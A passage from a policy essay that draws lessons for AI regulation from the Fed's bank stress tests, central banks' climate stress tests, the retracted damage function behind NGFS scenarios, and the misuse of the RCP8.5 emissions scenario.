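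The Fed never kept its stress-test models completely secret. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of them, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it released more about certain equations and key variables and showed how the models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios. The Federal Reserve Board (2019) said this would improve public understanding while preserving its ability to test banks independently.

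### The theory of secrecy

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) weighs the harm from keeping the Fed's model secret against the harm from banks gaming the test. To illustrate the first with invented figures, suppose a bank is considering lending to small manufacturers, and its own records suggest that such loans would lose 6 per cent in a severe recession. The Fed's model projects a loss of either 3 or 9 per cent, and the bank doesn't know which.

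If the Fed publishes the model and the figure turns out to be 3, the bank can game the test by filling its books with these loans while holding capital for half the loss it expects. If the Fed keeps the model secret, the bank may turn away good borrowers because the figure might be 9 and it cannot risk failing the test. Secrecy can therefore lead banks to invest too little in things that society wants.

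The regulator can deal with the second problem by making the test easier, so that banks have less to fear from an unlucky figure. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may be worthwhile even then, for instance if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital would do little damage. In the second case, gaming the test matters less because its consequences are mild. The most severe AI risks have grave consequences, which favours keeping part of a test secret. But a developer facing a secret test could also hold back a useful and safe product for fear of failing, and a regulator should weigh that against the benefits of secrecy.

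Publishing results is a separate decision from publishing models. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) studies a regulator that knows which banks are likely to run short of money. Banks can protect one another against such shortages while nobody knows which of them will need help, but if the regulator publishes what it knows, the strong banks have no reason to take part. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. For the same reason, no company would sell fire insurance on a house it knew was going to burn down.

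Goldstein and Leitner found in the 2015 version of their paper that the regulator should reveal nothing in normal times, when the banks together have enough capital to share the risk. In bad times, when the average bank is too weak for this arrangement to work, the regulator should reveal part of what it knows to prevent a market breakdown. This argument applies less well to AI than the one about models. AI developers don't insure each other against dangerous releases the way banks share the risk of running short of cash, so publishing results would disrupt less risk sharing.

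### Signs that banks learned the test

The Fed's test results were predictable even though its models were secret. Glasserman and Tangirala documented in 2015 that the tests became less informative as they became routine, a finding relevant to any test repeated every year. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, describes an analysis of the 2015 to 2017 rounds that also found the outcomes highly predictable. The concern was that banks could optimize their balance sheets for the test and neglect risks that are more unusual or harder to detect.

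If a bank's business hardly changes and next year's hypothetical recession looks like this year's, its projected losses should be similar, so predictable results don't prove gaming. They do show that a bank can learn a good deal about the regulator's secret model by watching its results. An AI regulator that ran the same hidden test on every new AI model and told developers their scores would presumably face the same problem.

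Confidential data that large banks report to the regulators also provide some evidence that the banks moved credit away from loans that lose heavily in the test scenarios, which made their portfolios more alike. This shift looks the same whether or not the projected losses are realistic, but its effects differ. A bank that cuts back on loans that would really collapse in a recession has reduced its risk, which is what the Fed wants. If the loans only look bad because the scenario or the model is wrong, the bank has improved its score and some sound borrowers have lost their credit.

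Banks could also copy the Fed's estimates. *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?*, which Finadium reposted from the New York Fed's economics blog, looks at whether a bank holding company (BHC, the parent company of a bank) whose projections differed from the Fed's in one year moved towards them in the next. An earlier comparison of the industry's totals had given mixed results. The economists were concerned about imitation because a bank that copies the Fed has stopped modelling its own risks, and the Fed loses a second opinion.

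### The decision to open the models

The Fed changed course in December 2024, in a press release titled *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024). It noted that large banks had more than doubled their capital since the tests began, although other rules also changed over that period, so the increase cannot be credited entirely to the tests. The Fed made the change because the test results determine how much capital a bank must hold, and courts had become less willing to let agencies impose such requirements without open procedures. Banking groups sued the Fed the same month, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules.

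In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing the models and consulting the public on the scenarios. According to a staff memo from the Federal Reserve Board (2025), the model documents would generally contain the equations, variables and coefficients, the assumptions and limitations, the reasons for each choice, and the alternatives. This is close to what OFHEO published. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) adopted that year's scenarios largely as drafted in October. It also kept the banks' existing stress-test requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models.

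The Fed finalized the rules on 30 September 2026, again by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, a bank's capital requirement will depend on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level, according to 鲍's report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

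Supporters argue that disclosure is fairer and could improve accuracy. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said when the Federal Reserve Board (2025) announced the proposals that nobody should set capital requirements in a way "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". On accuracy, Kupiec points out in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders cannot check a secret model, so little is known about how accurate these models are, and an inaccurate one can misdirect credit. The banking groups add that they can plan better when they know what the requirement will be.

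Opponents think the banks will use that knowledge to hold less capital for the same risk. Some members of Congress compared the published models to an answer key, according to Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key*. Michael Barr, the only governor who voted against the final rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and thus the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, considers the test increasingly hollow. He thinks the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

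The experience with OFHEO partly supports this concern. It also lends some support to Kupiec's argument, because Frame and colleagues could work out what was wrong with OFHEO's model only because OFHEO had published it. But they did so in 2015, seven years after the collapse. Outsiders could have run much of the same check in 2006, yet publication did not lead to a correction in time. For the Fed, I think the lesson is less about gaming than about delay, because a yearly consultation on major model changes could make it slow to fix a model that it knows to be wrong.

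The Fed is in a better position than OFHEO was. It writes a new recession scenario every year, while OFHEO's house-price path was based on one region in the 1980s and did not change. It also does not need Congress to approve its budget. But consulting on the scenarios weakens the protection that timing used to give. A bank that sees a draft before the Fed records its portfolio can sell the assets that would do badly. The reform includes a new test calendar, and how well it works will depend largely on whether the Fed records portfolios before it releases the draft.

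### Herding and correlated errors

A common stress test can make banks more alike even if none of them tries to cheat. Rhee and Dogra (2024) show how in *Stress tests and model monoculture*. An earlier version, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), sets out the model in detail.

In the model, two kinds of crisis are possible, and the regulator understands only one of them well. Some banks choose projects that pay off in the first kind of crisis, and others choose projects that pay off in the second. Both types of bank are useful because investors want some income whatever happens. There are also bad banks, whose projects never pay off. The regulator's test correctly identifies banks of the first type but cannot distinguish the second type from the bad ones.

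If the first state has probability *p* and a share *g* of the sound banks prepare for it, the benefit to society from the mix is

*p* ln *g* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *g*)

The logarithms are there because losing income hurts more when there is little of it. The expression is largest when *g* equals *p*, so if the first state has an 80 per cent chance, 80 per cent of banks should prepare for it and 20 per cent for the other.

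Once the regulator publishes the results, banks of the second kind fail the test alongside the bad ones, and investors charge them more or refuse to lend. Banks foresee this and choose the first kind of project instead. If the share of sound banks doing so rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of their projects that pay off in the second state falls from 20 to 5 per cent. This can happen without any bank lying or copying another, because each is sensibly avoiding looking risky to a regulator whose model is incomplete.

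In this model, publishing the results after banks have made their choices never does harm and often helps, because it steers money away from bad banks. The harm comes from banks expecting publication when they choose. Dogra and Rhee conclude that the regulator should commit in advance to publish when bad banks are either rare or very common, and to withhold the results otherwise. They also find that an easier test can be better, because letting some bad banks pass reduces the stigma of failure for sound but unusual ones. A regulator would struggle to defend that policy in public. The result is purely theoretical and depends on the regulator being unable to recognise sound banks that are different. A second scenario based on the other kind of crisis would remove much of the problem, but nobody knows how to write one.

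An AI developer could face the same pressure, because money spent on protection that the reference scenario ignores would not improve its result.

A short formula shows how much herding can cost. Suppose *n* assessors estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each has variance *s*², and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

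[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

More assessors shrink the second term but not the first. For six assessors the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Number of independent estimates that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17*s*² | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.50*s*² | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.83*s*² | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00*s*² | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.8, six assessments are little more informative than one. Even a thousand would leave a variance of about 0.8*s*², which is higher than the variance from two independent estimates.

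A prescribed input raises *r*, but it may also lower *s*², because a regulator with good data could choose a better number than most companies would. Suppose the companies' own estimates have a correlation of 0.2, so that the average of six has a variance of 0.33*s*². If the mandate raises the correlation to 0.8, the official scenario must cut the variance of each estimate by 60 per cent to keep the average as accurate as before. A cut that large would be hard to achieve for something as uncertain as the number of future cyberattacks.

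Regulators usually compare each firm's result with a limit rather than averaging the results, so it matters whether the harm comes from one failure or from many at once. Suppose each of six assessments has a 10 per cent chance of being disastrously too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one assessment is wrong and a one in a million chance that all six are. If the errors are identical, both chances are 10 per cent. Identical errors are much worse for banks, because a banking system can often absorb one failure but not six. For an AI risk where a single bad release could cause a catastrophe, identical errors could be safer, as long as the common assessment is at least as accurate as the separate ones. Where harms from several releases add up, or where one developer's sound system could help contain another's, the situation is closer to that of the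 banks.

The usual remedy for herding is to use several scenarios and models. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre in London, recommends several scenarios, with banks and their supervisors building separate models and running their tests at the same time. US practice has moved away from this. Since 2020 the Fed has tested banks against only one severe recession, most banks take part only every second year, and most have less obligation to produce figures from their own assumptions and models. The Fed therefore has fewer independent estimates to compare with its own, just as it is making its models easier to copy.

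## Climate stress tests of banks

In its capital test, the Fed writes the scenario and runs the models. In climate stress tests, a central bank usually supplies the scenario and each bank estimates its losses with its own models. These tests therefore show how comparable results are when assessors share a scenario but little else. They also provide a recent example of shared error, because many supervisors take their climate scenarios from one organisation, which in 2024 based part of them on a paper that the journal *Nature* later retracted.

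### From a climate story to a loan loss

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a voluntary group of 147 central banks and supervisors. The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* describes the NGFS scenarios as a common starting point for supervisors analysing climate risk.

Each scenario begins with a narrative about climate policy. The NGFS (2025) summarises three scenarios from Phase V, the set it published in November 2024. In "Net Zero 2050", governments adopt strict policies early, and warming is 1.5°C at the end of the century. In "Fragmented World", they act late and unevenly, and warming reaches about 2.4°C. In "Current Policies", they add no new policies, and warming reaches about 3°C.

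Models then turn the narrative into numbers. Three integrated assessment models, which combine the energy system, land use and the climate, produce paths for emissions and for the carbon price. The carbon price is the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, which summarizes how strict climate policy is. A damage function converts warming and other changes in the weather into lost economic output. A model of the world economy uses these results to project national output and other economic variables.

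Banks face two kinds of climate risk. Transition risk comes from the move to a low-carbon economy, for example when a high carbon price ruins a coal company that owes a bank money. Physical risk comes from warming, for example when floods destroy the value of mortgaged houses. Strict climate policy increases transition risk but reduces physical risk in the long run.

The supervisor adapts the NGFS's scenarios to its own country, and the banks estimate the effects on their borrowers. Banks that use the same official carbon price can still reach different results, as an invented example shows. A cement company emits 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, pays $30 a tonne and makes a profit of $100m. The scenario raises the carbon price to $300, which adds $270m to its costs. Bank X thinks the company can pass two thirds of the increase on to its customers. The company's profit would then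 fall to $10m, and it could probably still repay its loan. Bank Y thinks the company can pass on only half, which would turn the profit into a loss of $35m. Bank Z also assumes two thirds but estimates the company's emissions at 1.5 million tonnes, and so arrives at the same loss as Bank Y.

### The Bank of England's exercise

The Bank of England launched its exercise in June 2021 with seven banks and building societies and the largest insurers. Its *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes three 30-year scenarios. In the first, governments act early, and the carbon price rises gradually from $30 to just under $900 by 2050. In the second, they wait until 2030, after which the price climbs steeply to more than $1,000 and causes a short recession. In the third, they take no further action, and warming reaches 3.3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2050.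 Scientists would expect that much warming only later in the century, but the Bank brought it forward so that some of the damage would fall within the 30 years.

The banks projected the largest losses for late action, about £110bn more than without climate risks. This was 30 per cent above the extra losses from early action. Across the scenarios, the losses of banks and insurers equalled about 10 to 15 per cent of their annual profits. The Bank concluded that they could bear the cost of the transition without much effect on their capital.

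Banks often lend to the same large companies, so the Bank could compare their loss estimates for the same borrowers. About a fifth of the banks' most significant corporate loans were to a company that another participant also lent to. For the same corporate customers, the highest loss estimates were on average around ten times the lowest. Some of this gap reflected real differences in the types of loan the banks had made. But the banks also disagreed about whether the companies would manage to carry out their plans to cut emissions, which the scenario left open.

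Measured over each bank's whole corporate portfolio, the highest loss rates were only about twice the lowest. Banks presumably overestimated losses on some customers and underestimated them on others, so some of their errors cancelled out. AI developers' errors would cancel out less, because each developer assesses a handful of models rather than thousands of loans.

The Bank had allowed different approaches because it wanted the firms to learn to model climate risk themselves. A stricter exercise could have produced closer agreement, but in this one a detailed narrative and a long list of official numbers, including growth paths for 59 sectors of the economy, were not enough to make estimates for the same borrower comparable.

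Many general insurers did not analyse the prescribed scenario because they used models from outside suppliers and could not set them to the Bank's flood and storm conditions. Those that could adjust their models typically projected much higher losses. The Bank's staff calculated that the increase in UK insurance losses could be up to four times what the firms had submitted. The banks' own figures showed clearly higher losses in the late-action scenario than in the no-action scenario, but much of that difference came from gaps that the staff found in the banks' modelling of physical risk. Correcting for some of these gaps raised corporate loss rates in the no-action scenario by 40 per cent, which brought the banks' total losses in that scenario up to around the late-action level.

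The Bank did not use the exercise to set capital requirements. If it had, the insurers with the least adaptable models would have benefited from their low estimates. An AI regulator could create the same problem by requiring a scenario that some developers could not test properly, because a weak test of a dangerous ability tends to make a model look safe.

The exercise also revealed two forms of herding. Few banks had built their own climate models, and many relied on the same small group of suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's model could affect several banks. The firms also planned similar responses, cutting back on much the same carbon-intensive sectors in all three scenarios, including the one in which governments did nothing about carbon. The Bank warned that fossil fuel producers could lose finance faster than renewable energy could replace them. The firms planned these similar responses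 even though their loss estimates differed widely, so a wide range of estimates does not guarantee that firms will act differently.

### The ECB's and the Federal Reserve's exercises

The European Central Bank (ECB) prescribed more in its 2022 test. It tested 104 banks but asked only the more advanced ones to project losses, according to its press release (ECB, 2022). The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) gives the results for those 41 banks, which had to use a common method as well as common scenarios. Supervisors questioned the submissions in three rounds and sometimes made banks change their inputs.

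The scenarios included three 30-year paths based on NGFS scenarios, a sudden rise in the carbon price over three years, a severe drought and heatwave, and floods across Europe. For the floods, the ECB divided the continent into four levels of exposure and set the fall in house prices for each, from 4 per cent in the safest areas to 45 per cent in the most exposed. All banks therefore used the same price falls, though their estimates of how many borrowers would default could still differ.

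The carbon price shock, the drought and the floods together produced losses of about €70bn. The ECB said this significantly understated the risk. Its scenarios did not include a recession, the banks' data and models were rudimentary, supervisors had not adjusted the final figures, and the exercise covered only about a third of the 41 banks' exposures.

Even with a common method, banks reported different emissions for the same companies. Many companies did not disclose their emissions, so banks estimated them or bought estimates from data suppliers, which used different methods. The differences were large for "Scope 3" emissions, which a company causes indirectly, for instance through its suppliers or the use of its products. In most sectors, these were also the largest part of total emissions. Similarly, 65 per cent of banks had to estimate some energy ratings for houses. As with Bank Z,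 a common carbon price cannot make results comparable if banks multiply it by different emissions.

Many banks' models also projected default rates that hardly responded to the shocks, so a low projected loss could mean either that a bank's loans were safe or that its model was insensitive to the scenario. Only someone who could inspect the model could tell which.

The ECB's stress test results had no direct effect on banks' capital, although supervisors considered them qualitatively in their annual review of each bank. BBVA Research's *Climatic stress tests* (2022) notes that no bank passed or failed and that the ECB published no results for individual banks. Each bank privately received a comparison with its peers. This helped banks and supervisors find weak methods, but it gave investors no way to distinguish between banks. Helping investors do so had been a main purpose of the American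 test in 2009.

The Federal Reserve's 2023 pilot was smaller, with six of the largest US banks, and had separate modules for physical and transition risks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Overview of the Pilot CSA Exercise*, banks made estimates for individual loans in selected portfolios and assumed their balance sheets would not change. One task was to estimate how a hurricane in the Northeast would affect property loans, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases results of pilot climate risk exercise* (2024).

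The banks used different methods for the physical module. According to the Federal Reserve's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights*, some used suppliers' catastrophe models, which simulate many events and the damage to each property. Others devised their own scenarios and had a supplier estimate the damage. Two banks with loans on the same street could report different losses because they had simulated different disasters. When it released the summary, the Federal Reserve (2024) acknowledged the wide range of approaches and the gaps in the data. The pilot had no consequences for capital or supervision, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

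None of the three central banks tied capital requirements to the results, so the firms had little reason to game the scenarios. The differences between their estimates probably reflect honest disagreement, poor data and unfinished models. The exercises therefore provide little evidence of how firms would behave if a common climate scenario cost them money.

### The retracted damage function

The NGFS's old damage function included only changes in average temperature. For Phase V, it was replaced with one from *The economic commitment of climate change*, a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in April 2024. The new function added temperature variability, yearly rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain. It also allowed a climate shock to affect economic growth for up to ten years.

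The lasting effects on growth accounted for most of the increase in projected losses. For example, if a hot year takes half a percentage point off growth and growth then returns to normal, output ends up about 0.5 per cent lower than it would have been. If the hot year also takes a tenth of a point off growth in each of the next ten years, an effect that is small and hard to measure, the loss triples to about 1.5 per cent.

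Under the previous set of NGFS scenarios, climate risks would reduce global output in 2050 by 2 per cent (Net Zero 2050) to 5 per cent (Current Policies), compared with a world without them. In Phase V, the range was 7 to 15 per cent, and the estimated physical losses from gradual climate change alone rose two- to fourfold (NGFS, 2024).

The NGFS had combined the old function with pessimistic assumptions, since it considered that function more likely to underestimate losses. When it adopted the new function, it also switched to middle-of-the-range assumptions, giving up this safety margin because it was confident in the new paper.

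In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the paper (Retraction Watch, 2025). In the first, critics noted that the paper projected a 62 per cent reduction in global output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies. They traced much of the difference to anomalies in the economic data for one country, Uzbekistan. When they excluded Uzbekistan, the estimate came close to the earlier ones.

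In the second critique, Christof Schötz argued that the paper understated the uncertainty in its results. Regional economies often rise and fall together, so, as with correlated risk assessments, a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent ones would. After correcting for this correlation, Schötz found that the results were no longer statistically significant.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly accepted the criticisms and revised their analysis. Their estimate of income loss after 26 years fell only from 19 to 17 per cent, but the margin of uncertainty widened. They agreed that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Schötz did not think the revision had solved the problem, because it still ignored many correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The three researchers replied that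 such correlations weaken with distance.

It is therefore unclear how wrong the NGFS's figures were. The error was small if the researchers' revision is right, but if the first critics are right, the true losses are probably much closer to the old estimates. If Schötz is right, the data are too weak to show which of them is correct.

The error affected the Phase V results that included gradual physical damage, either alone or combined with transition costs. In its statement on the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) explained that nearly all results for transition risk alone were still sound. So were a separate family of short-term scenarios and the estimates for sudden disasters, which came from the previous set. Banks that had used Phase V could therefore keep most of their work on the effect of a high carbon price, but could not rely on their main figures for a much hotter world.

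The NGFS had first warned users in August, when the critiques appeared. In an early notice on the scenarios' release page (NGFS, 2024), it said that the researchers' revision had "limited impacts on results". After the retraction, the NGFS told users to bear it in mind when using Phase V, and promised an updated method in the next set of scenarios at the end of 2026. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee. It accepts no liability for the use of its scenarios and reminds banks that they are responsible for their own risk management.

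The new Phase VI scenarios were not among the latest items on the NGFS publications page on 23 October 2026. *NGFS VI*, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's page about the modelling project, gives an end date of 31 December 2026. So almost eleven months after the retraction, the newest long-term NGFS scenarios still contained the faulty damage estimates.

### Did a shared source make the error easier to fix?

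A supporter of common scenarios could reply that the system worked. Critics found the error in one place, and the NGFS could warn everyone at once and list the affected results. If a hundred banks had each chosen a damage function without disclosing it, some might have used the same paper without anyone outside knowing, and nobody could have told their supervisors which results to distrust.

This is a real advantage, but much of it came from publication rather than common use. Other scientists could rerun the analysis because the paper and its data were open. They could not have done so with a secret model, such as those the Fed used to run. Official use may have helped by making the paper more prominent and attracting critics, but it already had more than 300,000 views, so they might have examined it anyway.

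A warning also helps users much less than a replacement does. Users knew from August 2025 that the figures were in doubt, but the NGFS works on a two-year cycle, so they had to wait or find their own solution. They could return to the previous set, which the retraction did not affect, but its economic data were older and the NGFS itself considered its damage estimates too low.

The NGFS adopted the new function about seven months after the paper came out, and the critiques appeared nine months after that. OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had the opposite problem, leaving an outdated model in its test for years. A regulator could reduce both risks by updating on a fixed schedule and requiring another team to reproduce any result that greatly changes the answer. The new function at least doubled estimated physical losses, which would have been a good reason for such a check.

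Luck also limited the harm. The faulty function came in with Phase V, and the supervisors' tests listed in Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* had all used earlier sets. The Bank of England, the ECB and the Bank of Canada had used Phase II, Singapore Phase III, and Hong Kong and Japan Phase IV. If every supervisor had been required to adopt the newest set as soon as it appeared, the error would have reached every test they ran in the following year. An AI regulator could plan for such variety by keeping the old version of a scenario in use beside the new one for a while and asking about any large difference in the results.

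Another safeguard is to share the scenario but vary the uncertain input. The EDHEC Climate Institute has fitted a different set of damage estimates, covering 191 economies, to the NGFS's scenarios. A bank can keep the NGFS's policy narrative and emissions and see how much its estimated losses depend on the damage function. A bank that ran both versions in 2025 would have had a second figure when the first lost its support. In the ransomware example, a regulator could similarly prescribe the criminal group and its target but ask for results at both 300 and 3,000 attacks a year.

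### Are the scenarios too mild?

The retraction concerned losses that may have been too high, but critics have long said that the scenarios understate the harm from climate change. The NGFS partly agrees, and warns that the economic effects could be worse than its estimates. Its scenarios leave out migration and most tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly). They also leave out long-term adaptation, such as better flood defences, which could reduce losses.

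The projected economic losses can look surprisingly small. In the ECB's no-action scenario, the European economy still grows by 57 per cent between 2021 and 2050, compared with 65 per cent if governments act early. In its three-year carbon price shock, output grows by 7.4 per cent instead of 10.5 per cent. The Bank of England chose an extreme temperature path for its no-action scenario, but UK share prices end up only about 20 per cent lower than they otherwise would. The scenario left out any wars or mass migration that such warming might cause. A scenario with an extreme hazard can produce a moderate loss if it omits the main ways the hazard causes harm.

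Some of the transition figures have also drawn criticism. In Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, Mike Coffin, the think tank's head of oil and gas, called it "very surprising" that the oil price rises in all the NGFS's scenarios. He would expect it to fall in the long run if the world used much less oil. If he is right, a bank that used the scenarios to test how oil companies would fare in the transition would underestimate the danger to them.

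Stress test results are most likely to give false comfort when people treat them as an upper limit. The Bank of England's finding that firms could bear the costs came with a long list of warnings, but a bank's board may remember only the finding. A common scenario makes this more likely, because a central bank's figure has more authority than a bank's own guess and other banks have similar figures. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an official scenario about amateur attackers and then cite the result as evidence that its model was safe in general.

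Making the scenarios harsher is not a simple remedy. The NGFS sharply raised its estimates of physical losses in 2024, but the paper behind the change was later retracted. The retraction doesn't show that the earlier, lower estimates were right, because the scenarios still omit some effects. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of a report on damage functions, recommends that regulators publish ranges instead of single estimates and pay more attention to extreme outcomes. This would suit both sets of critics better than another central estimate. The NGFS published a wide uncertainty range around its loss estimates in Phase V, but a bank that has to put one number into a model will tend to use the middle of the range.

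### What supervisors now require

*SS5/25* (2025) sets out what the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects of firms' routine climate scenario analysis. According to KPMG (2025), firms may choose the scenarios that best suit their risks, and those more exposed to climate change should do more analysis. For distant or unlikely scenarios, firms may rely more on narrative and judgement and less on precise numbers.

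The rules took effect on 3 December 2025, coincidentally the same day as the retraction. HFW's *PRA publishes its final updated supervisory statement on managing climate related risks* (2025) explains that firms had six months to compare their practices with the new expectations, after which supervisors could ask for evidence of this comparison. Firms did not have to close any gaps within that time.

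In the euro area, the ECB's guidance at the time of its 2022 test also let banks choose the scenarios. The ECB expected banks with material climate risks to consider how to include those risks in their own normal and adverse scenarios. After the test, however, it suggested that supervisors might have to give more guidance on how banks estimate missing data.

Supervisors have good reason to let banks choose their own scenarios, because a lender to farmers and a lender to airlines face different climate risks. But supervisors cannot add up or rank results from different scenarios, so the Bank of England and the ECB have run common exercises in addition to banks' own work.

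## Emissions scenarios in climate science

Climate scientists have shared scenarios for much longer than bank supervisors have. Since the 1990s, research groups have run their climate models on the same few emissions scenarios, which makes it easier to see where the models disagree. But many people mistook one of these scenarios, a worst case called RCP8.5, for a forecast, and councils in New Zealand included it in their rules for building projects.

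### Who writes the scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its projections of future warming start from scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. Integrated assessment models, the kind the NGFS uses, project emissions from assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Climate models then estimate the warming those emissions would cause.

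Early emissions scenarios included the IS92 set of 1992 and those in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* of 2000. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) recounts that when researchers needed new scenarios, the IPCC asked them to write their own. This fits the panel's role of assessing published research, not producing it. If the panel also wrote the scenarios, it would have to judge its own work, and its member governments could press for flattering assumptions about their own emissions.

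Climate researchers reviewed 324 published scenarios to choose the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Thirty-seven scenarios, from seven modelling teams, met the selection criteria, and each of the four chosen came from a different team. The number in each RCP's name is the radiative forcing in 2100, roughly the extra energy that human influence adds to the climate system, in watts per square metre. The lowest was RCP2.6 and the highest RCP8.5.

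The next set, completed between 2015 and 2017, used the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how societies might develop. Its highest scenario, SSP5-8.5, combined a storyline of fossil-fuelled growth with the same forcing as RCP8.5.

The newest set of emissions scenarios dates from April 2026. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* reports that about 80 scientists discussed the set at a workshop in June 2023, and a steering committee of 20 then took over the design. The committee sent drafts to an advisory group and the public before modelling teams supplied the numbers.

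The IPCC doesn't write the emissions scenarios it uses, but people outside the field rarely notice this. In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that "its own projections" were wrong, according to Eos, a science news magazine. Those projections used RCP8.5, a scenario from a team at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. Similarly, an AI regulator that asked outside experts to write its scenarios would probably be blamed for them.

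### What shared inputs reveal

When two groups run their models on the same emissions and one projects 3°C of warming and the other 4°C, the gap reflects differences in how they model the climate, not in how much coal they expect people to burn. Random variation in the weather may also explain part of it. To measure that variation, the designers of the 2026 set encourage each group to run every scenario at least five times from slightly different starting conditions.

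In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the new scenarios through 841 versions of a simple climate model. For the highest scenario, the middle 90 per cent of results ranged from 2.6 to 4.4°C of warming in 2100, a spread of 1.8°C with identical emissions. The central estimates for the lowest and highest scenarios were 1.6 and 3.3°C, a difference of 1.7°C. So uncertainty about how the climate will respond affects projected warming about as much as the whole range of emissions that the designers considered plausible.

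As in the climate stress tests, nobody passes or fails, so climate modellers have little reason to game these scenarios.

Scenario designers also have to decide which quantity to fix. In earlier rounds, every climate model received the same concentrations of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and estimates of how much they will absorb in a warmer world differ between models. Fixing the concentrations hid those differences, much as fixing the number of attacks may have hidden a real difference between Developers A and B.

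The new design therefore fixes emissions instead, for models that can handle it, and lets each model calculate the concentrations. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, expect this to produce a wider range of results that better represents the real uncertainty. They also ask the groups using fixed emissions to run at least one scenario with fixed concentrations, to show how much the change matters.

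Although shared inputs made the climate models comparable, the RCPs were not comparable with one another because each came from a different team with its own model. The gap between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 therefore reflected differences between the teams' models as well as differences in climate policy, and the 2011 overview warned against treating it as the effect of policy.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

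RCP8.5 was a "baseline", a scenario without climate policy. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), who developed it, described it as high compared with the rest of the literature. Its forcing was near the 90th percentile of published baselines. In the scenario, emissions roughly triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold, leading to about 4.9°C of warming in Hausfather's calculations. It looked less extreme in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had risen by 30 per cent in a decade and clean energy was expensive.

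Pielke notes in *The Real Costs of Implausible Scenarios* that the 2011 overview described three of the four RCPs as possible baselines: RCP4.5 as very low, RCP6 as medium and RCP8.5 as high. But the scenarios that the researchers chose to represent RCP4.5 and RCP6 included climate policy. That left RCP8.5 as the only option without climate policy, so many users took it as the world's default path and the other three as the results of policy. Richard Moss, another leader of the project, had warned in a presentation that RCP8.5 was not a reference case for the others.

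Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The two explanations are compatible. Energy modellers knew of many lower baselines, but a climate scientist who downloaded the four RCPs would not have seen them.

The mistake can greatly exaggerate the benefits of climate policy. A policy that would limit warming to 2°C avoids 2.9°C of warming when measured against RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues put average warming in published baselines at about 3.5°C. Measured against that average, the same policy avoids only about 1.5°C, roughly half as much.

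It is hard to say how common the mistake was. Pielke writes that tens of thousands of papers paired RCP8.5 as the reference case with other RCPs as policy cases, but gives no source for the number. Counting the papers that mention RCP8.5 would overstate the problem, because many used it properly as an extreme case. Someone would have to read a large sample and check how each paper described the scenario.

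Criticism grew in the late 2010s. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5 to happen. Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They said the worst case was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy became cheaper and coal use levelled off. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped lead work on both the RCPs and the 2026 set, has since said in an interview that "business as usual" was always the wrong description.

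### The case for keeping a high scenario

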